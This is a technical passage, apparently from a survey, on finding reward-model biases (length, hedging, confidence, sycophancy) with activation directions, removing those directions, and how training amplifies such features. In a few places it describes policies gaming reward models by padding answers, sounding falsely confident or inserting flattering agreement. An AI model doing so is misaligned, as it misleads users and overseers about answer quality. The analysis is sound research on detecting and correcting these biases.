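The easiest check is to compute the cosine between the confidence and hedging directions. It would be near −1 if they were true opposites, and a clearly positive value would confirm that they share a large component. A better test would compare a confident version of each answer with a hedged version of the same answer, so that neither side was the "good example". A researcher could also ask people to rate the quality of the existing positive and negative responses without telling them which concept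 the pairs were for.

Other networks show the same problem. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports that the directions for angry and happy speech in a speech model had a cosine of +0.69. Removing the component that four emotion directions shared changed the cosine to −0.56. In image classifiers, concepts can merge because they appear in the same pictures. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a set of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The beard and necktie directions were nearly the same, and steering an image generator towards neckties also added facial hair.

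### How a neutral feature can look rewarded

The toy network from earlier sections shows how little extra quality this takes. Its reward head has the weights (1, 2, 2). Suppose confidence now changes the activation by (2, −1, 0) and hedging changes it by (−2, 1, 0), so neither changes the score. Suppose also that the positives in both sets of pairs are somewhat better written, which adds (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to their activations.

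| Direction | Average difference | Mean score gap | Reward alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, equal quality | (2, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence, better-written positives | (2.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| Hedging, better-written positives | (−1.5, 1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| Confidence, after removing the quality direction | (1.67, −1.33, −0.33) | −1.67 | −0.26 |
| Half of confidence minus hedging | (2, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

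The change in quality is 39% as long as the change in confidence, but it gives a neutral feature about the same reward alignment as verbosity had on Skywork. It also makes the opposite feature look rewarded.

Removing the quality direction afterwards overcorrects in this example. The true effect of confidence overlaps slightly with quality, so the removal also takes out that overlap and makes confidence appear to be penalised. Subtracting the hedging average from the confidence average works better here because the quality difference is the same in both and cancels. If the positives were better written in only one of the two sets, half of that difference would remain.

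### How many concepts are there?

A component shared by many directions also makes a list of concepts look more varied than it is. Eldagla and colleagues measured this with effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, introduced as a continuous version of the number of independent rows in a matrix. To calculate it, stack the concept directions as rows and find the matrix's singular values, $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which measure how much of the set lies along each of several perpendicular axes. Then convert them to shares and take the exponential of their entropy:

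$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Two directions of length one have an effective rank of 2 if they are perpendicular, and 1 if they are identical or exactly opposite, because opposite directions lie along the same axis. The safety and values directions had a cosine of 0.98, so their singular values would be $\sqrt{1.98}$ and $\sqrt{0.02}$, or 1.41 and 0.14, which gives an effective rank of 1.36.

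The whole eleven-concept library had an effective rank of only 3.48. Eldagla and colleagues later kept one of the five overlapping quality concepts and added six stylistic ones. The new set of twelve had an effective rank of 5.19, so choosing more distinct concepts reduced the overlap, though much of it remained.

### Designing better pairs

Careful pair design prevents many of these problems before any calculation. One formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request for a professional email summarising quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. The two requests differ in audience, medium and level of detail as well as formality. Scherbakov and colleagues avoided much of this unintended variation by having the writer first create a shared setting and then write both stories from it.

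For a reward model, a researcher can have a writer produce both versions from the same answer, keeping every factual claim. Rewriting only the version that shows the concept would add the writer's style to that version alone. The researcher should check that both versions are equally correct and, unless length is the concept, have about the same number of tokens. Several writers should produce pairs for the same prompts, preferably models from different companies and at least one person.

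The set should also include control concepts. One is the opposite of the concept under study, computed from separately written pairs. Its reward alignment should have the opposite sign. Another is a nonsense concept. For example, the researcher could ask the same writer for more and less "Tuesday-like" answers without defining the phrase. If these pairs produced a reward alignment of 0.3, the writer would probably be putting more effort into whichever side the instructions called positive, and a similar value for verbosity would be weak evidence that the reward model favours verbosity.

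Differences in quality may remain despite these precautions, so it is worth recalculating each reward alignment after removing a quality direction from the concept direction. If $a$ is the concept's reward alignment, $b$ is the quality direction's, and $c$ is the cosine between the concept and quality directions, the new value is

$$a' = \frac{a - bc}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

The formatting direction had a reward alignment of 0.36 on Skywork. The average difference between the responses people preferred and rejected in Community Alignment had an alignment of 0.45. If the cosine between these two directions were 0.5, removing the second from the first would reduce formatting's alignment to 0.16. If the cosine were 0.8, formatting's alignment would fall to zero.

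Such a fall can occur even if the original result was real, because any direction that captures quality lies partly along the reward direction, and removing it also removes some real reward. Preferred responses may also contain more formatting, in which case this quality direction includes the bias under study. It would be safer to derive the quality direction from correct and incorrect answers with the same length, tone and layout.

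Research on emotion directions uses a broader correction. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) describes removing the main axes of variation in activations for neutral text, using enough axes to account for half of the variation. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) warns that this may also remove information about the concept. Scherbakov and colleagues think the method reduces confounding but doesn't eliminate it, and they prefer matched pairs.

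The final direction needs testing on responses where the concept and the suspected confound conflict. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) show why in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. They studied a small language model that failed to recognise contradictions because it always answered "entailment", meaning that one statement follows from another. They built a direction from the average difference between successes and failures, and adding it raised accuracy on the contradictions to 100%. But when they added it on problems the model already handled, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The direction had mostly pushed the model towards the word "contradiction". A direction extracted by a different linear method failed in almost the same way, so averaging was not the cause. For confidence, the equivalent test would use confident but thin answers and hedged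 but thorough ones, to see whether the direction tracks confidence or thoroughness.

Every reward alignment should also have a margin of error. The researcher can draw a new set of pairs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then rebuild the direction and recalculate the cosine. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values gives an approximate interval. For the library's score tests, Nadaf recommends such intervals and at least 30 pairs per feature. Resampling adds noise, which makes the cosines slightly too low, but the interval for the mean score gap doesn't have this problem.

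A confidence interval from one writer's pairs covers only the variation between those pairs. For the repetition pairs, each writer's interval could be narrow even though different writers' pairs give different directions. With several writers, the researcher can resample the writers as well as the pairs. Two or three writers are too few for a reliable interval, so it is better to show each writer's result separately.

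## What happens when the direction is removed from the reward model?

Removing (or "nulling") a concept direction from a reward model tests whether the direction carries the preference attributed to it. If it does, the reward model should stop favouring or penalising the feature in new responses, and its other judgements should change little. In five reward models, removal largely passed this test for length and hedging but failed for sycophancy, because it removed useful agreement along with the harmful kind.

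### Editing the activation or the head

Nulling an activation means subtracting the part of it that lies along the concept direction $v$:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The reward head then scores what is left:

$$w \cdot h' + b \;=\; w \cdot h - (v \cdot h)(w \cdot v) + b \;=\; \big[\,w - (w \cdot v)\,v\,\big] \cdot h + b$$

The bracket is the head's weights minus their component along $v$, so editing the head once gives every response the same score as editing each response's activation. Fein and colleagues edit the activations, while *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the head. Editing the head adds no computation at scoring time, but activation edits are easier to switch on and off.

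In the toy network, $w$ is (1, 2, 2), the confidence direction $v$ is (0.894, 0.447, 0), and $w \cdot v$ is 1.789. Subtracting 1.789 times $v$, which is (1.6, 0.8, 0), leaves the new weights (−0.6, 1.2, 2). The first weight changes sign because confidence raised the first number by 2 and the second by 1 on average, and the two weights must offset each other for that combination to add nothing to the reward.

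The two edits are equivalent only if nothing nonlinear comes between the activation and the head. Removing the direction before the normalisation step shortens the activation and changes the divisor, so the score differs somewhat from the one the edited head would give. An edit in an earlier layer has no equivalent in the head, because later layers still process the result. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) make this kind of edit in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They suppress fewer than 2% of a reward model's neurons and find the signals for surface features mainly in early layers.

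To remove several directions, a researcher first replaces them with perpendicular ones that span the same space. Otherwise, the subtraction would remove any overlap between the original directions more than once. The researcher can also multiply the subtracted part by a strength $\alpha$, which multiplies the mean score gap on the original pairs by $1-\alpha$. A strength of 0.5 therefore halves the gap, and a strength above 1 reverses it.

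### Why the original pairs prove nothing

Confidence originally raised the score by 5, 7 and 0 points on the three toy pairs, for a mean of 4. With the new weights, the gaps are −0.6, 4.6 and −4.0, for a mean of zero. The mean must be zero because the average difference between the pairs, (2, 1, 0), lies entirely along the removed direction. The same would happen with badly written pairs or a meaningless concept, so a zero mean on the pairs used to find the direction is not evidence for the diagnosis.

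Confidence still affects individual scores too. The standard deviation of the three gaps rises slightly, from 3.6 to 4.3.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a related result for corrections that estimate how much a feature contributes to the score and subtract that amount. The measured reliance on the feature falls to zero by construction on the data used for the estimate. They show how this can mislead with an existing length correction, which fits a curve of score against length across many prompts and subtracts it. The correction reduced the average correlation between score and length over the whole pool from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts all four of the newer reward models ended up with negative correlations. In three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

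For a new pair of responses whose activations differ by $\delta$, nulling changes the score gap by

$$-(w \cdot v)(v \cdot \delta)$$

How much removing the direction narrows the reward gap between a new pair of answers depends on how strongly the reward model's head rewards the direction and how far the two answers differ along it. If new confident and hesitant answers differ mainly in other ways, removal will leave most of their gap in place. How far the gap closes on new pairs is therefore a test of the direction.

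### Length

Fein and colleagues presented their removal experiments at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. After removing the length direction, they repeated the accuracy test on maths solutions. An unbiased model would be equally accurate whether the correct solution was concise or padded.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before → after | Verbose correct solution, before → after |
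|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa's 37-point drop is a success, since the model had been picking the correct solution only because of its length. Without the length direction, it performs slightly below chance on both kinds.

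The four newer models penalised verbosity, so removing the direction raised their accuracy on verbose solutions. The same subtraction can correct a bias for or against verbosity because the sign of $w \cdot v$ determines whether long responses lose or gain reward. However, AllenAI's model still did 6.4 points worse on verbose solutions after the removal, and the improvement for the Llama-based Skywork model was not statistically significant.

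Fein and colleagues also applied the directions to RewardBench 2, whose prompts cover much more than school maths. DeBERTa's rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, so the direction carried over well. The correlation rose on the newer models, most on AllenAI's, from 0.37 to 0.44. These models' scores already rose with length on this benchmark, so removal strengthened an existing tendency, though Fein and colleagues count it as a partial correction of the penalty on length. The correlation alone can't establish whether the change is an improvement, because that depends on how often the longer responses were better.

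### Hedging

The results for hedging are stronger. Fein and colleagues built the directions from one set of questions and tested them on thousands of others from four collections. Before removal, putting a hedge in front of the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. After removal, the average penalty was −0.4 points. The Llama-based Skywork model had scored hedged correct answers above plain incorrect ones 46% of the time, and removal raised this to 72%, about the same as its accuracy without a hedge.

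These tests used the same hedging phrase as the original pairs, so they show that the direction works on new questions, but not whether it works on new ways of expressing doubt. To check this, Fein and colleagues collected the 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where removing the direction changed which response a model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed, on a scale from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40. The difference is modest but matches the prediction, and the responses were not written to illustrate hedging.

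Hedging still affected the models' scores after the direction was removed. When a model ranked the plain answers to a question correctly, it scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. When the model ranked the plain answers wrongly, the hedged version won more often in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

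The original reward models had favoured the direct version in nearly all of these cases, whether or not they could answer the question. The toy example shows how such a pattern can emerge. Nulling removes the average effect but leaves the differences between pairs, and here those differences partly tracked whether the reward model could recognise the right answer.

### How much to remove

A related experiment shows that removing a direction completely can be too much. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which confidence level scored highest. They then calculated the rank correlation between that level and whether the model ranked the correct answer first. A high correlation means the model rewards stated confidence mainly on questions it gets right. They then removed the directions for the three confidence levels at different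 strengths.

| Reward model | Original | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for both Qwen-based models but cut it by more than half for both Llama-based ones. This is probably because the Llama-based models already gave extra reward for high confidence mostly where it was justified, so the directions contained useful information as well as bias. Removing the directions at half strength helped AllenAI's model and made no real difference to the Llama-based Skywork model. Removal at strength 1.5, which reverses the reward along these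 directions, left almost nothing useful.

No single strength suits every model, and we can identify the best one for each only because the table shows all the results. A developer would have to choose it using separate data, and could expect somewhat smaller gains.

### Side effects

Removing a direction also removes anything else that lies along it. Fein and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy using RewardBench 2, where the five models originally averaged 70.1%. Removing the length, position or uncertainty direction alone, or all three along with the stated confidence direction, reduced the average by less than one percentage point. No model lost more than 2.3 points in any condition.

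The formal test was lenient, since it would have accepted a loss of up to 5 points, roughly the difference between first and fifth place on the benchmark's leaderboard, but the observed losses were much smaller. These small losses are at odds with *SteerRM* (2026), which reports that directly suppressing activations harms performance because features are entangled, and suppresses finer-grained features instead. Both findings may be right, since the harm depends on which direction is removed and at which layer.

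Scores can also change substantially while accuracy stays nearly the same. On one of the three Skywork models, removing the uncertainty direction shrank the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. Yet no Skywork model's accuracy changed by more than 0.6 percentage points.

About three quarters of that model's average score gap between good and bad responses therefore came from a direction built from a single hedging phrase. Hedging is unlikely to explain so much of the difference between ordinary responses. The direction probably also contained a more general signal of quality, and the rest of the activation held enough of that signal to preserve the rankings. The change in scale still matters in training, because dividing all the score gaps by four has the same effect on the optimal policy as quadrupling the penalty $\beta$. This is one reason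 Lamparth and colleagues ask developers to report the scale of the scores before and after a correction.

### Choosing among 64 drafts

Best-of-N selection is a harder test, because the reward model has to choose among many similar responses to one prompt. Fein and colleagues built a new length direction for this test from 293 open-ended AlpacaEval prompts. They used a small language model to sample 64 responses to each prompt, then subtracted the average activation for the two shortest responses from the average for the two longest. They tested the direction on 512 other AlpacaEval prompts, with 64 candidates each.

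Removing the direction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. A language-model judge, adjusting for length, preferred the responses selected after removal to those selected before it slightly more than half the time for four of the reward models (51.5% to 54.4%), but only 46.2% of the time for AllenAI's.

Fein and colleagues replaced the maths direction for this test, so the result doesn't show that the original works on open-ended prompts. They acknowledge that the choice of data used to build the direction matters in such settings. Ordinary long and short responses differ in more than length, so the new direction may also capture some of the extra detail that makes longer responses better. That could explain the result for AllenAI's model, though the experiment doesn't test this.

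On maths questions, where answers can be checked, removing the direction raised average accuracy when choosing among 64 attempts from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. Their scores were already almost uncorrelated with length among these attempts (−0.02 to 0.03), so there was little to correct. A penalty that is large on deliberately padded solutions can make little difference when choosing among responses that a language model actually writes.

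### Biases that one direction doesn't capture

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues built a direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's suggestion. They then measured how often a reward model that would otherwise choose the right answer switches to the user's wrong one, and how often a model that would otherwise choose a wrong answer switches to the user's correct one. A good correction would lower the first rate and preserve the second.

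Averaged over all five models and four question sets, removing the direction reduced helpful agreement (from 51% to 27%) more than harmful agreement (from 44% to 38%). This problem is clearest in AllenAI's model. On the school maths questions, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%, and its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%.

The direction represents agreement in general, but agreement is sycophantic only when the user is wrong. To remove just the sycophantic kind, a researcher would need a direction that separates it from agreement with users who are right. The linear classifiers described earlier had little success in finding one.

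Those classifiers were part of a broader test in which Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a feature, removed the direction it used, and trained another on what remained. If one direction holds all the linear information about a feature, the second classifier should do no better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.5).

| Distinction | First classifier, range over five models | Second classifier |
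|---|---|---|
| Verbose or concise | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged or direct | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position of the chosen answer | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Harmful or helpful agreement | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Writing style of particular language models | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

Hedging best fits a single direction. Length also does in most models, but the smallest Skywork model clearly encodes it along more than one. Fein and colleagues consider both style and sycophancy too complex for a linear correction. Their figures support this less well for style than for sycophancy, because the second classifier detected no more of style than of length.

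A feature can also have a clear direction without that direction explaining the bias. All five reward models were more accurate when the correct option appeared at certain positions in a list. Removing the position directions eliminated most of this bias in DeBERTa on maths questions, where the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the standard deviation went from 7.6 to 7.7, even though a second classifier did little better than guessing after one direction was removed. If the head gives almost no reward along a direction, removing that direction has almost no effect. The Skywork model probably scores correctness differently at different positions, instead of adding a fixed bonus for some of them.

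An earlier method used a penalty instead of removal. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear classifier on a reward model's activations to recognise sycophantic responses, then subtracted a multiple of its output from the reward:

$$\hat r = r - \lambda\, s$$

Here $s$ is the classifier's sycophancy score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the classifier has weights $p$ and reads the same activation as the head, the penalty also edits the head, changing its weights to $w - \lambda p$. Nulling subtracts just enough that the direction earns no reward, whereas a penalty can subtract more. Papadatos and Freedman set $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward.

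They tested the penalty using best-of-N selection on feedback about 300 poems. With the original reward, considering more drafts made the feedback depend more on whether the user claimed to like the poem, but with the penalty it made the feedback depend less on this. The poem test didn't measure whether the penalty also reduced useful agreement, so this result is consistent with the later failure.

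### Directions built from a reward model's mistakes

Liu and colleagues started from errors instead of named surface features. They assembled 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one that might fool a reward model. Of these, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to introduce a single flaw, such as an invented court case or a reversed burden of proof. The flawed versions are only 1% longer on average. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark.

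For each of eight reward models, they picked the three or four legal categories where the model did worst on a small training set. In each category, they kept only the pairs where the model had scored the flawed answer higher, subtracted the good answer's activations from the flawed answer's, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then removed these three or four directions from the model's head at once. The table shows how often each model preferred the good answer on separate test pairs.

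| Reward model | Strength | Targeted categories | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2% → 85.5% | 73.1% → 77.5% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9% → 78.9% | 74.2% → 75.4% |
| GRM Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 46.5% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 84.4% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 75.1% → 92.4% | 85.5% → 86.5% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9% → 90.3% | 72.3% → 76.5% |
| FsfairX Llama-3-8B | 1.75 | 57.5% → 87.0% | 75.7% → 76.6% |
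| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | 1.10 | 65.9% → 84.4% | 91.2% → 89.6% |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2% → 88.4% | 82.8% → 80.9% |

Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 21.1 points on targeted categories, but the figures in their results table average 24.0. They also write that the other categories improved on all eight models, but the table shows small losses on three. Some narrower groups of questions had larger losses. On RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the worse response is often the more polished one, the GRM model's accuracy on maths fell from 36.2% to 28.9% and the smallest Skywork model's accuracy on code fell from 44.2% to 37.1%. Average accuracy on RM-Bench still rose for seven of the eight models, but this is not a fully independent check because Liu and colleagues had consulted the benchmark when choosing the strengths.

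Every strength in the table is above 1, so these edits do more than remove the targeted directions. At a strength of 2.5, RM-Mistral's head penalises them 1.5 times as strongly as it used to reward them. The test results show that this correction works, but they are weaker evidence that rewarding the directions caused the model's errors, because penalising a direction could improve a model even if rewarding it was not the cause.

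The directions' reward alignments are guaranteed to be positive by the selection of pairs, so they are also not evidence of a bias. In every selected pair, the model scored the flawed answer higher, which means that $w$ times the activation difference is positive, so the average is too. The mean cosine was 0.24 when the directions were computed from only these pairs and −0.05 when they were computed from all the training pairs in the same categories. Even in the categories where the models did worst, they did not favour the flawed answers on average.

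Selection alone could produce a cosine of this size. The average direction came from about nine selected pairs. If the differences between responses were random but confined to 50 dimensions, nine pairs chosen for having a positive gap would give a cosine of about 0.3. The improvement on new pairs is the evidence that the directions represent something real.

One of the categories is also a careful test of confidence, because its flawed answers drop words such as "likely" and "generally" but are otherwise the same length and nearly the same text. On the Skywork model that Nadaf and Eldagla and colleagues examined, the cosine from all 20 training pairs was 0.10, compared with about 0.25 in both studies. Twenty pairs of legal text are too few to settle the matter, and noise shrinks the cosine, but we would expect a lower value if better writing had inflated the earlier figures. Across the eight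 reward models, this cosine ranged from −0.19 to 0.33, so reward models do not favour confident wording as a general rule.

### One direction or several

Liu and colleagues also tested whether their directions simply tracked length. They built a "style" direction from the difference between long and short good answers. Its average cosine with the error directions was 0.40, so the two overlap considerably. But the difference between paired answers along the style direction correlated only weakly with their difference in length (0.20). The overlap therefore seems to reflect a broader mix of elaboration and polish.

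Liu and colleagues then removed the two parts of each error direction separately. On the targeted categories, the share of good answers that the reward model preferred fell by 0.8 points on average when they removed only the style direction, and rose by 5.3 when they removed only the rest of each error direction. Removing the full directions raised it by 16.7, far more than the two effects combined. They conclude that the errors arise from directions that interact.

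A simpler explanation is that the effects of the two directions add up without interacting. Suppose a flawed answer gains 1.2 points from style and 1.2 from a feature specific to its category, but loses 0.4 for being wrong. It leads the correct answer by 2.0. Removing either bonus leaves it ahead by 0.8, so the model still makes the error. Accuracy improves only when both are removed, which puts the flawed answer behind by 0.4. Measuring the score gaps instead of counting errors would show whether the directions interact.

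*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on a reward model's activations to produce one number for each of seven surface features, including length, formatting, confidence and hedging. For each feature, it removes from the reward model's head the direction given by the covariance between that feature's number and the activation. If the feature is either present or absent, this direction is the same as the mean difference. Across five reward models, removing one such direction raised accuracy on three benchmarks by an average of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

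The small network also has its own direction for each feature, which it uses to reconstruct activations. Removing this direction instead of the covariance direction for the same feature gave gains of only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Removing the covariance directions for several features together increased the gains to 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, so most of the benefit came from the first covariance direction.

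All three benchmarks focus on cases where a surface feature conflicts with quality. One consists of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the original models scored that response higher only 33% of the time. A reward model that had started to penalise length would also do well on this benchmark. To limit this risk, the method accepts a removal strength only if accuracy on a separate set of ordinary preference pairs stays within a fixed margin of its original level.

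## When does a strong alignment point to a bias that can be exploited?

A strong reward alignment is a reason to look for an exploitable bias, but it doesn't establish one. Suppose verbosity has a cosine of 0.32 with the reward direction. The conclusion that a policy trained on this reward model will pad its answers without improving them depends on five premises:

1. Reward rises as the activation moves along the verbosity direction.
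2. Reward still rises when the quality of the response stays the same.
3. A policy can make its responses wordier cheaply, without the work that makes a long answer good.
4. Training takes verbosity beyond the levels in the preference data, where people's choices no longer constrain the score.
5. True quality doesn't rise along with verbosity.

The cosine is relevant only to the first premise, and it gives the sign of the effect but not its size. Testing the other premises requires matched responses, samples from the policy, a training run, and a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward model.

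### The hacking-risk flag

Nadaf's library flags a concept as a hacking risk if its direction aligns well with the reward direction and the concept is on a list of features reputed to be hackable, such as length or sycophancy. Users can set the list and the cosine threshold for alignment. The library also computes a risk score from the cosine and the size of the dose-response effect. On Skywork, that effect was nearly proportional to the cosine, so it added almost no information beyond the cosine itself.

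The flag therefore combines a measurement that reward rises along the direction with a prior belief, taken from the list, about everything else. On Skywork, helpfulness has a higher cosine than confidence (0.290 against 0.261), but only confidence would naturally be flagged, because of its name. This is a sensible way to decide what to investigate first, since a reward model is expected to reward helpfulness. But a feature's reputation comes from other reward models and policies, and may be out of date. Verbosity has the worst reputation, yet the four newer models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised padded solutions.

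### When the cosines and the score tests disagree

The library's score tests give more direct evidence of whether reward rises when quality stays the same. Each test except the one for sycophancy compares two versions of an answer that have the same content.

| Feature | Version with the feature, and its alternative | Pairs | Skywork $d$ | ArmoRM $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three to four times as long, or the original length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
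| Confidence | Authoritative, or hedged | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |
| Formatting | Headers and bullet points, or plain prose | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 |
| Sycophancy | Flattering agreement with a false claim, or an honest correction | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |

Cohen's $d$ divides the average score gap by the spread of the gaps, so it measures consistency more than size. Gaps of −1.0 and −2.8 points give a $d$ of −2.1 (without the usual correction for small samples), and so do gaps of −0.010 and −0.028. The −5.82 for sycophancy means that the two gaps were nearly equal, not that the penalty was large. A fifth test, for repetition, had only one pair, so the standard deviation was zero and $d$ came out infinite.

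With only two pairs, the sign of the average gap is also uncertain. If the gaps were −1.0 and −2.8, a 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about −13 to +10. Even the Skywork result for sycophancy would occur by chance roughly one time in ten if the true average were zero. Nadaf describes the built-in pairs as diagnostic, not statistical.

Chance could therefore explain why Skywork's results for length and confidence have the opposite sign to the cosines, but the results and the cosines could also both be right. If the positive examples in the concept pairs were better written, as the section on response pairs suggests, Skywork could reward good answers that sound confident while penalising the confident tone itself. The cosine would then be accurate, but there would be no bias towards confidence for a policy to exploit.

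The amount of the feature may matter too. A verbosity pair might contrast a terse answer with a full one, whereas the length test triples or quadruples the length of an answer that may already be complete. Reward could rise up to some length and then fall, and a single direction can't represent that change.

Fein and colleagues' larger tests on Skywork's three newer models support only one of the two negative results. The models penalise padding, which agrees with the length result, but they also penalise hedging, which conflicts with the confidence result. Skywork's apparent penalty for confidence is therefore more doubtful than its apparent penalty for length.

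A researcher could check whether the choice of pairs explains the conflict by computing the average score gap on the concept pairs and building directions from the score-test pairs. Nadaf's sample output on the library's download page shows positive biases for length, confidence and formatting on the same Skywork model, but the paper reports negative values for all three. The sample is probably a placeholder, so it doesn't help resolve the conflict.

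### Agreement and sycophancy

Nadaf explains the positive cosine for agreement and the penalty for sycophancy by saying that Skywork rewards agreement on substance but not flattery. This is one hypothesis among several. The flattering answer in the sycophancy test also endorses a false claim, so a penalty for errors would produce the same result.

Suppose the score rises by $a$ when an answer is correct and by $s$ when it agrees with the user. Agreeing then changes the score by

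$$s - a \ \text{ if the user is wrong}, \qquad s + a \ \text{ if the user is right}$$

With $a = 3$ and $s = 1$, agreeing with a false claim lowers the reward by 2 points, so the reward model passes the sycophancy test even though it adds a bonus for agreement. If the reward model doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones, $a$ is close to zero and agreement raises the reward by about 1 point. A policy could then collect the bonus on the questions where flattery is hardest to detect.

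There is little to exploit if Nadaf's hypothesis is right, but there is a real weakness if this one is. A third possibility is that $s$ is zero and the agreement direction has a positive cosine only because its positive examples were more accurate or better written. Eldagla and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.40 for sycophancy from about 50 pairs, so the penalty is less likely to be a chance result from two pairs. Their measurement doesn't show whether the penalty is for flattery or for error, unless the sycophantic answers were as accurate as the others.

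To separate these explanations, a researcher could write agreeing and disagreeing answers to users who are right and users who are wrong, all in the same tone. The average of the agreement effects for these two groups of users is $s$. Repeating the test on questions that the reward model can't answer would show whether the bonus for agreement matters most there.

### When a feature deserves its reward

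Confidence can be evidence of quality. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and it sounds confident in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then 67% of its confident answers are right, compared with 25% of its hesitant ones. A reward model that can't check the facts will rank these answers more accurately if it rewards confidence.

Training on that reward makes the policy sound confident every time. Only 50% of its confident answers are then right, so the bonus no longer tracks accuracy. The reward model hasn't changed, so the cosine on a fixed set of pairs is the same before and after training. Lamparth and colleagues account for this in their definitions, where both whether a feature is spurious and how strongly a reward relies on it depend on the set of responses.

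Features that are easy to produce lose their value as evidence of quality most readily. A policy can sound confident by deleting "probably", but it can't produce a valid proof by changing a few words. Agreement is also easy to produce. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes policies that insert phrases such as "you're right that" regardless of the answer's content.

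### How far training moves a feature

How much a feature grows depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change exactly for the optimal policy. Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's responses to a prompt that have the feature. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over those responses and $m_0$ the average over the rest, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Training changes the share by

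$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the starting policy almost never, or almost always, produces the feature. In the earlier example, a 0.5-point bonus with $\beta$ at 0.1 makes a response with the feature 148 times as likely relative to an equally good one without it. A feature that starts in 50% of responses ends up in 99%, one that starts in 1% reaches 60%, and one that starts in 0.01% reaches only 1.5%, even though all three could have the same reward alignment.

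When the penalty is strong and the policy moves only a little, the change is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the bars denote average rewards over the policy's own responses. This resembles the mean score gap on contrastive pairs, but the responses come from the policy, and their quality varies along with the feature. A pair that another language model wrote to exaggerate a feature may give a different gap.

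Stronger optimisation can even reverse the direction of the change, so a feature with a negative reward alignment can still become more common. Suppose responses with a feature score −1 90% of the time and +2 10% of the time, while all other responses score 0. The feature lowers the reward by 0.7 on average. With $\beta$ at 2, $m_1$ is 0.82 and $m_0$ is 1, so the feature becomes rarer. Lowering $\beta$ to 1 raises $m_1$ to 1.07, and the feature becomes more common because the exponential weights the few high scores so heavily.

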